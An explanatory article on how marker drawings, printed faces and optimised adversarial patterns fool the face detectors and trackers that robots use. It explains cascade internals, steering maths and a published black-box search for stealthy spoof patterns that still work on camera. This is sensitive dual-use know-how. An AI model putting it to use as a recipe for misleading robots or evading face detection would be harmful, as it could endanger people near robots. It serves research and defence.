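# How painted and printed patterns fool the face tracking of robots

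## How a robot finds and follows a face

Face tracking means finding a human face in a camera image and following it from one video frame to the next. Robots that deal with people use it to decide where to look and, if they have wheels or rotors, where to go. For example, a social robot turns its head towards a visitor, and a small rover drives after its owner and stops a metre short. The software responds to an arrangement of light and dark, which drawings, printed photographs and computed patterns can supply as well as a living head. The documented cases range from a marker drawing that fooled a hobby robot in 2011 to a printed umbrella that drew in tracking drones in 2026.

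### From camera frame to motor command

The robot's software first runs face detection on a single camera frame, which means deciding whether the image contains faces and where they are, but not whose they are. *DNN-based Face Detection And Recognition*, Wang and Feng's tutorial for the open-source vision library OpenCV, lists the full output of a small neural network called YuNet. The network produces one row of numbers for each face: the corner, width and height of a rectangle around it (the bounding box), the positions of the eyes, the nose tip and the corners of the mouth, and a confidence score for how face-like the content of the box is. The program drops every box whose score is below a threshold, and where several boxes overlap, it keeps the best one. A remaining box with no living face in it is a false positive. Nothing in the row identifies it as false, and the steering code doesn't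 use the image again.

The program then has to choose which face to follow, since the frame may contain two people and a poster, and the robot has only one head to turn. The usual rules are crude. The older detector in OpenCV's *Cascade Classifier for Object Detection* has a flag for finding the biggest object. jeffboudier's *Reachy Baby Yoda*, a community app for the small robot Reachy Mini, locks the robot's gaze on the nearest person, which with a single camera most likely means the largest box. Under such a rule, the robot follows a big print instead of real people who stand further back.

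Once the robot has chosen a face, it must follow that face through successive frames, which is face tracking in the strict sense. A simple robot runs the detector again on every frame, while larger systems link the detected boxes over time. In ROS (the Robot Operating System, a widely used open-source framework for robot software), the current package for this is *hri_face_detect*. It gives each face an identifier, by default a random string of five letters, and publishes a running list of the faces it is tracking. It also smooths the estimated position of each face. If the camera is mounted on a moving head, smoothing relative to the camera can distort the result, so the package lets the user pick a different frame of reference. A false positive that lasts for one frame in thirty barely moves the robot's motors, but a steady one does move them, and a printed face is steadier than a living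 person because it never turns away.

Face recognition, which determines whose face it is, is a separate step after detection, and a robot that follows whoever is there doesn't need it. Wang and Feng's tutorial uses a second network for recognition, SFace, which is about a hundred times the size of the detection network, YuNet (36.9 MB against 338 KB). The program crops and straightens the face that YuNet has found, and SFace converts the crop into a list of numbers. Two faces count as the same person if the similarity of their lists is at least 0.363.

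To move such a robot, a false face has to score above the threshold, be chosen over any other faces in view, and stay detected long enough for the motors to respond. It doesn't have to look like anyone in particular unless the robot follows only a person it recognizes, in which case the obvious choice is a photograph of that person.

### Steering by a rectangle

The controller reads the box's horizontal position and width, and uses the position to turn the head or body. If the centre of the box lies *d* pixels to one side of the image centre, the face lies at an angle θ from the camera's axis, with tan θ = *d*/*f*, where *f* is the focal length of the lens in pixels. For *f* = 600, an offset of 60 pixels means an angle of 5.7 degrees. A simple program can skip the angle and set the turning speed in proportion to *d*, so that the robot slows as the face nears the middle of the image.

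Distance is harder, since one camera image contains no direct measurement of depth. The program infers it from size. By similar triangles, a face of real width *W* at distance *Z* produces a box *w* pixels wide, with *w*/*f* = *W*/*Z*, and therefore

*Z* = *fW*/*w*.

The robot estimates the distance to a face as *fW*/*w*, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, *W* is the real width of the face, and *w* is the width in pixels of the box the detector draws around it. Nobody has measured *W*, so the programmer puts in a typical value. If *f* is 600 pixels and *W* is 0.15 m, a box 90 pixels wide gives a distance of 1 m, and a box 45 pixels wide gives 2 m.

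A printed face 7.5 cm wide, held one metre from the camera, produces a box 45 pixels wide. The formula returns 2 m, so a robot set to stay 1 m away drives forward until the box reaches 90 pixels, at half a metre. In general, the robot stops at its intended distance multiplied by the ratio of actual to assumed face width. Large prints cause the opposite error. A face 1.5 m wide on a poster ten metres away also fills 90 pixels, so the robot stays where it is, as it would for a person one metre away.

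The turning rule does not use *W*, so the size of a face affects only how the robot drives. Once the detector accepts a false face of any size, the camera turns to point exactly at the print.

A robot can make the same mistake without computing *Z*. In *Implementation Of The Viola Jones Algorithm For Face Detection And Tracking* (2022), Bezhanovski and Stankovski describe a face follower on Ricardo, a 3D-printable robot with tank tracks and a cheap Raspberry Pi computer. In an image 400 pixels wide, Ricardo drives forward when the face box is narrower than 120 pixels, backs away when it is wider than 150, and stands still in between. When the box enters a border strip at either side of the image, the robot turns toward that side, faster the deeper the box goes in. If the box reaches into both strips, the person is too close and the robot backs away. The 120- and 150-pixel thresholds still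 assume a normal face width. With any lens, the far edge of the zone where the robot stands still is a quarter farther away than the near edge, and a printed face half the normal width halves both distances.

This process runs in a closed loop, in which the robot's movement changes what its camera records next. If a turn falls short, the robot corrects the remaining offset using the next frame. This helps it follow a real face, but also makes it centre a printed one more and more exactly. Each turn towards the print can also push the real person closer to the edge of the picture and eventually out of it, leaving no competing box to choose.

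### Which detectors robots use now

Current robot software mostly relies on small neural networks. Version 2.2.2 of the ROS package hri_face_detect, from July 2025, uses YuNet to detect faces at greater distances and Face Mesh, a network from Google's MediaPipe library, to find many more facial points at close range. The package started in 2021 with MediaPipe alone, and YuNet became the always-on detector in October 2023, according to ROS's *Changelog for package hri_face_detect*. In 2022 the developers also added an estimate of the head's position and direction, computed by fitting facial points to a model head. This fit needs a head of known size, so a small print should produce a wrong distance, just as it does with the formula. The package is not only for hobbyists, since the robot maker PAL Robotics lists it under "social perception" in its manual, *hri_face_detect*.

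MediaPipe's own face detector, Google's *Face Detector*, uses a model called BlazeFace and returns a box with six facial points. Older MediaPipe documentation says the short-range model works best within 2 m of the camera and a full-range version within 5 m. Reachy Mini, a robot from Pollen Robotics, has head tracking off by default. Owners can switch it on in the *Reachy Mini Conversation App*, using either MediaPipe or a face detector from the YOLO family of fast object detectors.

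The thresholds differ a good deal. Google's default for BlazeFace is 0.5, but scores from different networks aren't comparable, so 0.5 alone doesn't show how easily BlazeFace accepts a drawing. It is fairer to compare programs that all use YuNet. OpenCV's default is 0.9, Wang and Feng's sample program uses 0.85, and the ROS package publishes any face that scores 0.75 or more. The ROS package also shrinks the image to half size first, which reduces computing time and lowers the scores. A low threshold makes sense for a robot because it has to detect people across a room. It probably also lets through more false positives, though the lower scores at half size probably offset some of that increase.

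The older Haar cascade, which compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, is still in limited use. OpenCV, which reports more than a million installs a day, released version 5 in June 2026 and moved the cascade from the main library to a collection of extra modules. Mallick (2025), who described the plan in advance, recommended detectors based on deep learning instead. But the official OpenCV tutorial still teaches the cascade, with ready-trained face models, and robots running version 4 have it in the main library. Bezhanovski and Stankovski chose the cascade because they judged deep learning too demanding for a computer that costs less than 50 dollars. That reason looks weaker now that a 338 KB neural detector is available.

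### Spoofed inputs and adversarial patterns

A spoofed input is a depiction of a face, such as a drawing, a photograph or a mask, shown to the camera in place of a person. It tends to work on a detector for the same reason that people see a face in it. A computer produces an adversarial pattern through search or optimisation, trying changes and keeping those that push the system towards an error, whether or not people see a face in the result. The categories overlap because an attacker can optimise a photograph. But making an adversarial pattern requires some access to a model, whereas anyone with a pen can make a spoofed input.

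Researchers usually sort attacks by how much access the attacker has to the model. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has the model's architecture, parameters and training data. The attacker can then calculate which change to the pattern raises the score fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, such as a label or a confidence score. The attacker submits many images, observes the outputs, and may train a substitute model that behaves like the original. A pattern made for one model often works against another, which researchers call transfer. An attacker who relies on transfer may know nothing about the target model, so "black-box" describes these attacks well enough, though Guesmi and colleagues class them separately as "grey-box". Robots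 may be easier to attack than the black-box category suggests, because some face detectors, such as YuNet and BlazeFace, are free to download. An attacker who correctly guesses which one a robot uses can get the network's parameters.

It matters at least as much whether the attacker alters a file or places an object in front of a camera. In a file, the attacker can set any pixel to any value, and the model receives exactly that value. Doing this to a running robot requires access to the data path between camera and software, and an attacker with that access may have simpler ways to cause trouble. Placing an object in the room requires no such access, but its pattern must still work after printing and despite the effects of lighting, viewing angle and the lens. Guesmi and colleagues give such constraints as the reason researchers have studied physical attacks less than digital ones. A robot's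 movement makes the task harder still, because a pattern that works at three metres may fail at two. High success rates on image files are therefore weak evidence that an attack will work on a robot.

There is little research on face-following robots. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems with bodies, lists 29 adversarial attacks on machine vision, 15 that alter images digitally and 14 that it classes as physical. None is listed as targeting a face detector. The earliest, from 2017, involved the humanoid robot iCub, but it altered the robot's images digitally and targeted object recognition. Guesmi and colleagues cover twelve vision tasks, including face recognition but not face detection. Much of the evidence on face-following robots therefore has to come from work on related problems and a few direct demonstrations.

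### What a robot stands to lose

The easiest way for a picture of a face to fool a robot is to hold its attention. In Pollen Robotics' *Greetings Demo*, Reachy Mini looks for a face, tracks it, and takes a nap if it finds none for a while. In the Baby Yoda app, the robot starts to dance after 25 seconds with no one in view. A portrait on the wall could keep either program busy while a real visitor standing beside it goes unnoticed.

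Tracking errors are more serious when they make the robot move. Li and colleagues stress that errors in perception carry over into plans and actions and grow as they do. Pollen Robotics, in its *Face Tracking* instructions for the earlier robot Reachy, advises users who start the program automatically to have somebody nearby in case the head moves unexpectedly. That advice concerns ordinary malfunction, and a head on a table can't do much damage, but a rover or drone that gets twice as close to a person as intended can hit them.

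A false face enters the ROS list of tracked faces just as a real one does, and any other program on the robot can read that list to decide whether to greet, talk or wait. The detectors described above don't distinguish living faces from depictions, which is a separate task called presentation attack detection. ROS does track bodies separately and then match them to faces, with a confidence that falls as the distance between face and body grows. This might expose a face on a bare wall, but a print that somebody holds in front of their chest could be matched to the body behind it.

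## A face drawn with a marker pen

In March 2011 Lucas Doyle got face detection working on Stonebot, a robot he was building at home, and then drew a face with a magic marker. OpenCV's face detector classified the drawing as a face. Doyle's account in the blog post *Face Tracking with Stonebot* (Stonelinks, 2011) is anecdotal. He doesn't give the number of attempts, the distance or any details of the lighting, or say whether the camera turned to follow the drawing. Stonebot couldn't drive yet, so a false face could at most have made it move its camera.

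Doyle also noticed that the detector, OpenCV's Haar cascade, could miss real faces because of the wrong lighting, glasses or long hair. He accepted these errors because the method was fast, which mattered on a laptop of that time.

### Tests on drawn faces

In the student project *Face Detection and Recognition of Drawn Characters*, Chau ran OpenCV's cascade for human faces on 1,000 drawings of Japanese anime characters, each with a single face. The cascade found 17.5% of the faces, while Imager::AnimeFace, a detector made for such drawings, found 53.6%. According to Chau, the human-face cascade does poorly because it needs a large difference in brightness between eyes and cheeks, and anime artists fill large areas with nearly constant tone. Chau also says that existing detectors do reasonably well on drawings shaded like photographs, but gives no figure for such drawings.

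Somebody who wants to fool a robot has a better chance than the 17.5% average suggests, because they can draw for that purpose and discard the drawings that fail. About 175 of the drawings passed even though nobody made them to fool a robot.

Jha, Agarwal and Agarwal (2018) report much higher rates in *Bringing Cartoons to Life*, which tested detectors on 500 colour cartoons and caricatures of public figures. Their Haar cascade, which they had trained on cartoons, found 57% of the faces and 69% of those looking straight ahead. This shows that the cascade's simple measurements can capture a drawn face, but it is weak evidence of how a robot would respond if its cascade had been trained on photographs. A detector based on the directions of edges (histograms of oriented gradients, or HOG) found 71% of the faces, and a neural network, MTCNN, found 78%.

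Both tests used image files rather than drawings held up to a camera. Together with Doyle's post, they make it plausible that a stock cascade accepts some drawings but rejects most, at least in the anime style.

### Brightness added up in rectangles

Viola and Jones (2004) describe the method behind the cascade in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*. The detector checks one square window of the image at a time, at a base size of 24 by 24 pixels, and uses only shades of grey. Its basic measurement, a rectangle feature, is the sum of the pixel values in one rectangle minus the sum in a neighbouring rectangle of the same size. Other versions use three or four rectangles. A window has about 160,000 such features, counting every position and size.

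Adding up pixels again for each rectangle would take far too long, so the program first builds an integral image. This is a table that holds, for each point (*x*, *y*), the sum of all pixels above and to the left of it:

*ii*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *i*(*x*′, *y*′), over all *x*′ ≤ *x* and *y*′ ≤ *y*.

The sum inside a rectangle of any size then takes four look-ups. If *A* and *B* are the table values at the top left and top right corners, and *C* and *D* are those at the bottom left and bottom right, the sum is *D* + *A* − *B* − *C*. Two adjacent rectangles share two corners, so a two-rectangle feature takes six look-ups. Measuring a face that fills half the picture therefore takes no more look-ups than measuring a tiny one.

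The sum does not depend on how the pixels are arranged inside the rectangle. A rectangle that is half black ink and half white paper has the same sum as one filled evenly with middle grey. A few thick lines can therefore have the same effect on the sum as the soft shadow of an eye socket.

A brighter lamp raises every difference, so the detector divides each feature value by the standard deviation of the pixel values in the window, a measure of how widely they spread. If the light doubles, the difference and the spread both double, and the result stays the same. *An Analysis of the Viola-Jones Face Detection Algorithm* (2014) describes this step as normalising both the mean and the variance.

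The numbers in this example are invented. A feature subtracts the average brightness of a band across the eyes from that of an equal band across the cheeks, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A window passes if this difference, divided by the standard deviation of brightness across the window, is at least 0.5. Both drawings use ink of brightness 30 on paper of brightness 230. The ink covers 25% of the eye band and 10% of the whole window in the marker drawing, but only 5% of the eye band and 2% of the window in the fine pen drawing.

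| Window | Eye band | Cheek band | Standard deviation | Normalised difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real face | 90 | 140 | 40 | 1.25 | passes |
| Marker drawing | 180 | 230 | 60 | 0.83 | passes |
| Fine pen drawing | 220 | 230 | 28 | 0.36 | fails |

The eye band of the marker drawing is twice as bright as that of the real face, and brighter than the real cheeks, but this doesn't affect the result because the feature compares the two bands only with each other. Using a pale grey pencil instead of ink wouldn't change the result either, because if the marks are half as dark against the paper, the difference and the standard deviation both halve and their ratio stays the same. Line thickness does matter, since thin lines leave the eye band almost as bright as the cheeks. This fits Chau's explanation of why flat drawings fail, and it may be part of why a marker worked for Doyle.

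### From one feature to a detector

A single feature makes a poor detector, because many things are darker at the top than lower down. Viola and Jones combine features by boosting, which builds one reliable classifier from many unreliable ones. Each weak classifier compares one feature with a threshold and votes "face" or "not face". In each round, the training program (a variant of the AdaBoost algorithm) picks the weak classifier with the smallest weighted error on the training images. It then raises the relative weight of the images that this classifier got wrong, so that the next round concentrates on them.

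A weak classifier with error rate ε gets the voting weight α = ln((1 − ε)/ε). The window passes if the "face" votes carry at least half the total weight. Viola and Jones report error rates of 0.1 to 0.3 for features picked early and 0.4 to 0.5 for later ones. An error rate of 0.1 gives a weight of 2.2 and 0.45 gives 0.2, so one feature with the lower error rate counts as much as eleven with the higher rate.

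The features selected first in training are also the easiest to draw. Viola and Jones found that the first feature measures whether the eye region is darker than the upper cheeks, and the second measures whether the eyes are darker than the bridge of the nose.

The program arranges the boosted classifiers in a cascade, a series of stages that a window must pass. The first stage contains only those two features, and it lets through nearly all faces and about half of everything else. The second has ten features and rejects 80% of non-faces. The whole detector has 38 stages and 6,060 features, but most windows fail so early that the program computes an average of only eight features per window. The training program lowers each stage's passing mark until almost every face in a set of check images gets through. This also lets some non-faces through each stage, so the detector needs many stages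 to remove them.

A drawing has to pass all 38 stages. Dark eyes get it through the first, and the training data probably explains why the other 37 would accept it. Viola and Jones used 4,916 faces from the web as positive examples and took their negative examples from 9,500 pictures without faces. Each later stage learned from windows in those pictures that the earlier stages had wrongly accepted, so the stages became good at rejecting the accidental face-like patterns of ordinary scenes. But whoever sorted the pictures would probably have counted a drawn face as a face and left it out of the negative set. If so, no stage had to separate drawings from real faces.

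This is an inference, but the benchmark that Viola and Jones used supports it. Five of its 130 images contain line-drawn faces, and detecting a drawn face counts as a success. A rival group left out those five images, which removed 24 of the benchmark's 507 faces, and Viola and Jones presume that the group's detection rate would have been lower if it had included them. Viola and Jones's own detector missed about 40 of the 507 faces at a typical setting, so we can't tell from the totals how many of the drawn faces it found.

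To search a whole image, the program slides the window across it a pixel or so at a time, then enlarges the window by a quarter and starts again. An image of 384 by 288 pixels takes 12 window sizes. Small shifts hardly change the sums, so a real face usually passes in several overlapping windows, which the program averages into one bounding box.

Viola and Jones also list conditions under which the detector fails, and these apply to drawings too. It can detect faces tilted up to about 15 degrees sideways or turned up to about 45 degrees towards profile. It usually misses a face with covered eyes but usually still detects one with a covered mouth. A painted pattern therefore has to be roughly upright and frontal, with an eye region darker than the cheeks and the bridge of the nose, and enough of the rest of the face to pass the detector's later stages. It can leave out colour, skin texture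 and depth, and probably the mouth.

### Why one in a million is not rare enough

The power of a cascade comes from multiplication. Castrillón-Santana, Lorenzo-Navarro and Hernández-Sosa, in *An Study on Ear Detection and its Applications to Face Detection*, give the example of 20 stages that each pass 50% of non-faces and 99.9% of faces:

0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.00000095 and 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98.

About one non-face in a million gets through, along with 98% of the faces.

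In tests, cascades produce roughly as many false detections as theory predicts but miss more real targets. On their benchmark, Viola and Jones counted 78 false detections in 75 million windows, about one in 960,000, while finding 92.1% of the faces. Castrillón-Santana and colleagues trained 20-stage cascades that found 86% of left ears and 83% of right ears in new pictures, well short of the predicted 98%. Removing the last six stages raised those rates to 94% and 93%. In theory, the removal should also multiply false detections by 2⁶, or 64. The measured increase was about 98-fold for left ears and 42-fold for right ears.

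An error rate of about one in a million windows still gives a robot frequent false faces, because the program checks so many windows. Suppose it checks 100,000 in each frame, which is modest, since Viola and Jones checked about 145,000 per image even with coarse steps. At 0.95 errors per million windows, that makes 0.095 false faces per frame, or nearly three per second at 30 frames a second, so a robot that turned towards each of them would be moving constantly.

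That figure was calculated as if windows were independent, but neighbouring windows in a frame share most of their pixels, so if one passes by accident, those beside it often pass too. Viola and Jones noticed such clusters around some types of false positive and merged them into single detections. Successive frames are also similar. When the robot and the room are both still, the program checks nearly the same 100,000 windows 30 times a second and gets nearly the same results. An average of 0.095 per frame could therefore mean that nine rooms out of ten produce no false faces, while the tenth produces one in almost every frame, which is steady enough to make a robot turn.

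Programmers can filter out isolated errors by having the software report a face only where several detections overlap. Chau raised this minimum number of neighbours to reduce false positives. The filter is unlikely to stop a good drawing, which should produce a cluster of overlapping detections just as a real face does.

The one-in-a-million rate applies to ordinary background, and someone who draws a face has chosen a pattern unlike ordinary background. The drawing's chance of passing could lie anywhere between the rate for non-faces and the rate for faces. Chau's result gives a chance of about one in six for an anime drawing and a stock cascade.

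### Ratio templates on Cog

Before the cascade existed, MIT's humanoid robot Cog found faces with a ratio template, a method with far fewer parts. Scassellati (1998) adapted it from work by Pawan Sinha in *Eye Finding via Face Detection for a Foveated, Active Vision System*. The template lays 16 regions over a patch of 14 by 16 pixels, takes the average brightness of each, and checks 23 relations between pairs of regions. A relation holds if the first region is more than 1.1 times as bright as the second and the difference exceeds a small threshold that screens out camera noise. Halving the light halves the brightness of both regions and leaves their ratio unchanged, so the template needs no separate correction for lighting.

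Scassellati first required any 18 of the 23 relations. On about ten minutes of video with one of three people always in view, this rule removed almost all false positives and still found at least one face in every image. He then divided the relations into 11 essential and 12 confirming ones. A patch counts as a face if it satisfies at least ten of the essential and eight of the confirming relations, so the program can drop it as soon as two essential relations fail. This made the search four times as fast with no visible loss.

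To pass, a painted pattern needs eyes darker than the surrounding face, a nose brighter than its surroundings, and most of the other brightness relations met by a margin of 10%. Up to five relations may fail, if no more than one of them is essential. The pattern doesn't need colour, sharp outlines or any detail smaller than a region. An outline drawing on plain white paper fails the relation that compares the forehead with the temple, because both are blank and their ratio is 1. The rules therefore suggest that a shaded drawing should do better on this template than a line drawing, but Scassellati reports no test with drawings.

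Cog also used motion to decide where to look for faces. The program examined a location if something had moved there within the last five frames. Scassellati also wanted the robot to find people who were sitting still, so the program examined any location that it hadn't checked for three seconds, and kept examining places where it had found a face within the last five frames. It would therefore have examined a motionless picture on a wall within three seconds.

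A robot's movement can correct some errors but not others. On 48 still photographs, the template found only 34 faces (71%), and the people it missed under every lighting included a man with a full beard and a person with dark-rimmed glasses. On the moving robot, in a cluttered laboratory, the system pointed its camera correctly and captured an eye in 131 of 140 trials (94%). False faces in the background caused two of the nine failures. One was a chance alignment of somebody's clothing with the background, which no longer looked like a face once the cameras had turned towards it. Scassellati argues from such cases that a robot with a second chance would usually correct itself.

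That argument works for accidental resemblances, which tend to depend on one viewpoint, but a drawing on a flat sheet still looks like a face after the camera has turned towards it. In those trials Cog also moved its eyes only after a face had stayed in place for six cycles, which a drawing pinned to a wall easily does.

### Following the colour of skin

A program can follow a face by its colour, without looking at its features. *Computer Vision Face Tracking For Use in a Perceptual User Interface* (Bradski, 1998) introduced CAMSHIFT (Continuously Adaptive Mean Shift), which Bradski used to control computer games with head movements. The program samples the user's face once and counts how often each hue occurs. In every later frame it replaces each pixel with the probability that its hue belongs to skin, producing a grey picture in which skin is bright.

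The program then moves a search window towards the brightest area. It computes three sums over the window, *M*₀₀ = Σ*I*, *M*₁₀ = Σ*xI* and *M*₀₁ = Σ*yI*, where *I* is the skin probability at pixel (*x*, *y*). It moves the centre of the window to (*M*₁₀/*M*₀₀, *M*₀₁/*M*₀₀), the centre of mass of the skin colour, and repeats this until the window stops moving. The window's width is 2√(*M*₀₀/256), where 256 stands for the highest possible pixel value, and its height is 1.2 times the width because faces are longer than they are wide. In the next frame, the program starts its search from this window.

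The tracker doesn't use the eyes, nose or mouth, and Bradski points out that the camera needn't even be in focus. A painted pattern therefore needs only a connected patch of the right hue. The tracker estimates distance from the patch's area, so it treats a larger patch as a nearer face. Bradski's program checked the patch's proportions only to decide whether its estimate of head tilt was usable.

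Doyle's drawing would have failed to fool CAMSHIFT if it was black ink on white paper. Hue is unreliable in very dark pixels and undefined in colourless ones, so the program ignores pixels with very low brightness or saturation, as well as very bright ones. That removes both the ink and the paper. CAMSHIFT would accept a blank sheet of skin-coloured card as a target, but a cascade would not, because the card has no contrast to measure.

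Once the program is tracking a face, it is partly protected from distractions. Bradski ran five sequences with other faces moving in the background, and they disturbed the measured horizontal position by less than half a pixel on average. A rival patch has to cover much of the tracked face to take over the window. At the start, however, the program places its window at the centre of all the skin-like colour in the scene, so a large object of that colour can pull it away from the person.

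Robots had this problem with ordinary objects that nobody had painted to fool a robot or to resemble a face. *A Multi-Modal System for Tracking and Analyzing Faces on a Mobile Robot* (Wilhelm, Böhme and Gross, 2004) describes Perses, a robot meant to approach customers in a home improvement store. Its skin-colour detector gave high values to a door, and in one recorded sequence it picked out a place on a wooden shelf. The team also expected trouble from tins of dye on the shelves the robot drove past.

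Perses therefore combined colour with two other checks. It gave more weight to skin-coloured areas that its sonar measured as nearby, which removed the distant shelf, and then turned its head and checked a close-up with a Viola-Jones detector. On pictures from the store, that detector found 57% of faces and wrongly accepted about 2.5 image windows in a million. A shaded face painted in skin tones and held a metre away would have the colour, distance and shading that these checks test for, so it would probably pass, though Wilhelm and colleagues didn't try it.

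### What survives in a sketch

A hand-designed face detector has to rely on features that stay the same under different lighting and on different people. Absolute brightness changes with both, but some relations hold for nearly everyone in most kinds of light, such as the eyes being darker than the cheeks. Bradski chose hue for the same reason. He claimed that people of all skin colours, apart from albinos, have nearly the same hue and differ in saturation, which his tracker mostly ignored.

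A sketch of a face can leave out the exact skin tone, the pores and the gradual shading, and people will still recognise it as long as it has dark eyes in the right place on a lighter background. A detector that ignores those details in order to work on everyone can't reject a drawing for lacking them. The sums and ratios it calculates can also match those of a face in images that people don't see as faces.

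Drawings don't always fool face trackers. Most of Chau's anime drawings failed, and a black line drawing lacks the hue that CAMSHIFT needs. A drawing's success depends on whether it keeps the properties that the programmer chose. An artist may keep them by chance, or on purpose if they know the method.

A designer could make a face detector stricter, but it would then miss more real people. Cog's template already missed the bearded man, and Doyle's cascade already had trouble with glasses. Castrillón-Santana and colleagues tested a stricter rule on a standard collection of 5,171 faces. They kept a detected face only if further cascades found at least two features from among the eyes, nose, mouth and ears. False detections fell from 6.57% to 1.85%, but the share of real faces found also fell, from 71.55% to 65.94%. Even a simple marker drawing may pass this check, because it usually has two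 eyes and a mouth, and the further cascades compare brightness in rectangles just as the face detector does.

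## Images that only the machine reads as a face

People near a robot can recognise a marker drawing of a face and guess why the robot has turned towards it. A pattern that fools the detector but doesn't look like a face to people would be much harder to notice. McCoyd and Wagner (2016), in *Spoofing 2D Face Detection*, tried to make such patterns for the Viola-Jones cascade, with guarded entrances in mind rather than robots. Holding up a photograph of someone else's face would alarm a guard, but a visitor could hold a notebook with an oddly patterned cover against their chest, and the system would register an extra person.

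Cascades also make this kind of error with ordinary photographs. In *Understanding Fake Faces*, Natsume, Inoue and colleagues (2018) ran one on two large image collections, discarded every detection that contained part of a person, and were left with 26,006 false faces. They write that these look extremely different from real faces to people. They then trained a neural network to separate the false faces from other image crops, without showing it any real faces, and it recognised 99.7% of real faces. This suggests that false faces and real ones share a structure that people don't notice. But the test may be partly circular, because the cascade had rejected the other crops, so the network could have learned to imitate the cascade.

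The cascade also misses most of the faces that people see in objects. It detected a face in 1.06% of 1,313 photographs in which people see one, such as pictures of tree bark and wall stains. It detected one in 0.84% of the same number of pictures with no face at all, a difference of about three photographs.

### Mixing a face with granite

McCoyd and Wagner started with small greyscale photographs of faces, 120 pixels high and 96 wide. Their first idea was to blend each photograph with a cover image in which nobody sees a face, such as a granite texture:

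spoof = *r* × cover + (1 − *r*) × face.

The share *r* is the same for every pixel. The researchers hoped to find a value of *r* at which the detector still found the face but people didn't. For all three covers they tried, the detector stopped finding the face long before people did.

| Cover image | Detector loses the face above | People lose the face at about |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 16% cover | 58% cover |
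| Sand | 8% cover | 74% cover |
| Even grey | 45% cover | 95% cover |

Granite and sand have their own light and dark patches, which disturb the cascade's comparisons between rectangles. The result for grey is more surprising, because blending with an even grey only lowers the contrast, which the detector corrects for. In theory, the face should stay detectable until rounding to whole grey levels destroys it. McCoyd and Wagner don't explain the result, but OpenCV's code may reject windows with very little contrast.

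Next they picked a percentage of the pixels at random and replaced them completely. They made 300 random versions for each cover at each percentage, and none hid the face while still passing the detector. But a few images still passed with 29% of their pixels replaced. Mixing the two methods also failed, though some random choices of pixels kept passing long after most had stopped. So it mattered which pixels changed, not just how many, and the detector itself could help to choose them.

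In one method, McCoyd and Wagner estimated how sensitive the detector was to each part of the image and made the largest changes to the pixels it was least sensitive to. This made the results worse, because it slowly stripped the picture down to its key facial features, which people recognised at once.

### A search that needs only yes or no

The method that worked changes one pixel at a time. The program picks a pixel at random, moves its brightness halfway towards that of the cover image, and runs the detector again. It keeps the change if the detector still finds a face in nearly the same place, and otherwise undoes it. It stops when changes no longer pass this test. The picture gradually becomes more like the cover while the detector continues to find a face in it. The program doesn't measure what people see, so the method assumes that a picture looks less like a face to them as it gets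 closer to the granite in the cover image.

Machado, Correia and Romero, in *Expression-Based Evolution of Faces* (2012), called a yes-or-no output inadequate for guiding a search. This was true in their case because they started from random formulas that generate abstract images. The detector rejects nearly all of these, and a yes-or-no output doesn't show which came closest to passing. Their program therefore recorded how many stages of the cascade each image had passed, and by what margin. McCoyd and Wagner started with a face, which the detector already accepted. The cover image guided their search, and they needed the detector only to detect when a step had gone too far.

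This earlier work also weakens two of McCoyd and Wagner's statements. They write that a yes-or-no output forced them to invent a new method, but Machado and colleagues had taken graded scores from OpenCV's version of the same detector. The restriction applies only to attackers who can't access the detector's internal values. McCoyd and Wagner also write that nobody had published work on stealthy spoofs of face detection. Machado and colleagues wanted to make portraits rather than stealthy spoofs, but all 90 of their runs produced images that the cascade accepted, and they saw anything like a frontal human face in only 14 of those runs.

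They used three of OpenCV's pretrained cascades. Images that scored well on one of the first two tended to score well on the other, but the third, OpenCV's default, gave high scores only to images from searches guided by that cascade. McCoyd and Wagner attacked the default, which was probably the hardest of the three to fool. The result also suggests that a pattern that fools one cascade may not fool another, even one from the same library.

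The detector accepted all of McCoyd and Wagner's new patterns when they were given as image files. This was guaranteed, because the program discarded every change the detector rejected. More importantly, the granite, sand and white versions didn't stand out as faces to the two researchers. In other versions, they could see a grid over the face area, presumably a trace of the cascade's rectangles.

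### Why the patterns failed in front of a camera

When McCoyd and Wagner showed these images on a tablet and filmed them with a webcam, the detector no longer found a face in any of them. The search had altered each image until almost any further change would lose the detection, so even a slight disturbance between the screen and the detector could be enough.

The researchers put the tablet in a low-glare box with the webcam in a fixed position and measured how test images on the screen came out on camera. The average of 300 video frames of an even grey was brighter in the middle. Single frames differed from this average by random noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 grey levels out of 256. Thin bars came out blurred, dark areas lost contrast, and light areas gained it. The researchers wrote a simulation of these effects and of the enlargement on the screen, where each pixel of the pattern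 covered about four by four camera pixels. The simulation left out lens distortion, which they assumed was slight, and the misalignment between the two pixel grids.

McCoyd and Wagner don't report which effect did the most damage. The change in contrast probably mattered more than noise and blur, because the detector averages brightness over rectangles, which cancels out much of the noise and blur but not the change in contrast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the camera leaves brightness values of 30 and 230 as they are but darkens 130 to 110. A rectangle of half dark and half light dots (30 and 230) still averages 130, but a rectangle of even grey drops from 130 to 110. The detector now measures a difference of 20 levels between two rectangles that previously had the same average.

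### Ten detections out of ten

In the improved search, each candidate image went through the simulated camera before reaching the detector. Since the noise was random, the detector could find a face in an image on one attempt and miss it on the next. When the search tested each change only once, it soon accepted by luck a change that left the face detectable only one time in ten. It couldn't recover, because most of the available changes were also bad. Requiring two detections out of three, or four out of five, didn't solve the problem.

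The next table shows why. Assuming the tests are independent, it gives the chance that the search accepts a change, depending on how often the detector finds the face afterwards.

| Detection rate after the change | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 92% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.05% | almost 0 |

The search tries thousands of changes, so it will soon accept some that have only a 19% chance of passing. McCoyd and Wagner settled on requiring a detection in all ten of ten tests, which nearly always rejects a change that halves the detection rate. This rule still accepts a drop to 90% about a third of the time, so an image can become less reliable by small steps. They point out that repeated noisy tests turn a yes-or-no answer into a rough confidence score, which could help in attacking other systems that don't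 reveal one.

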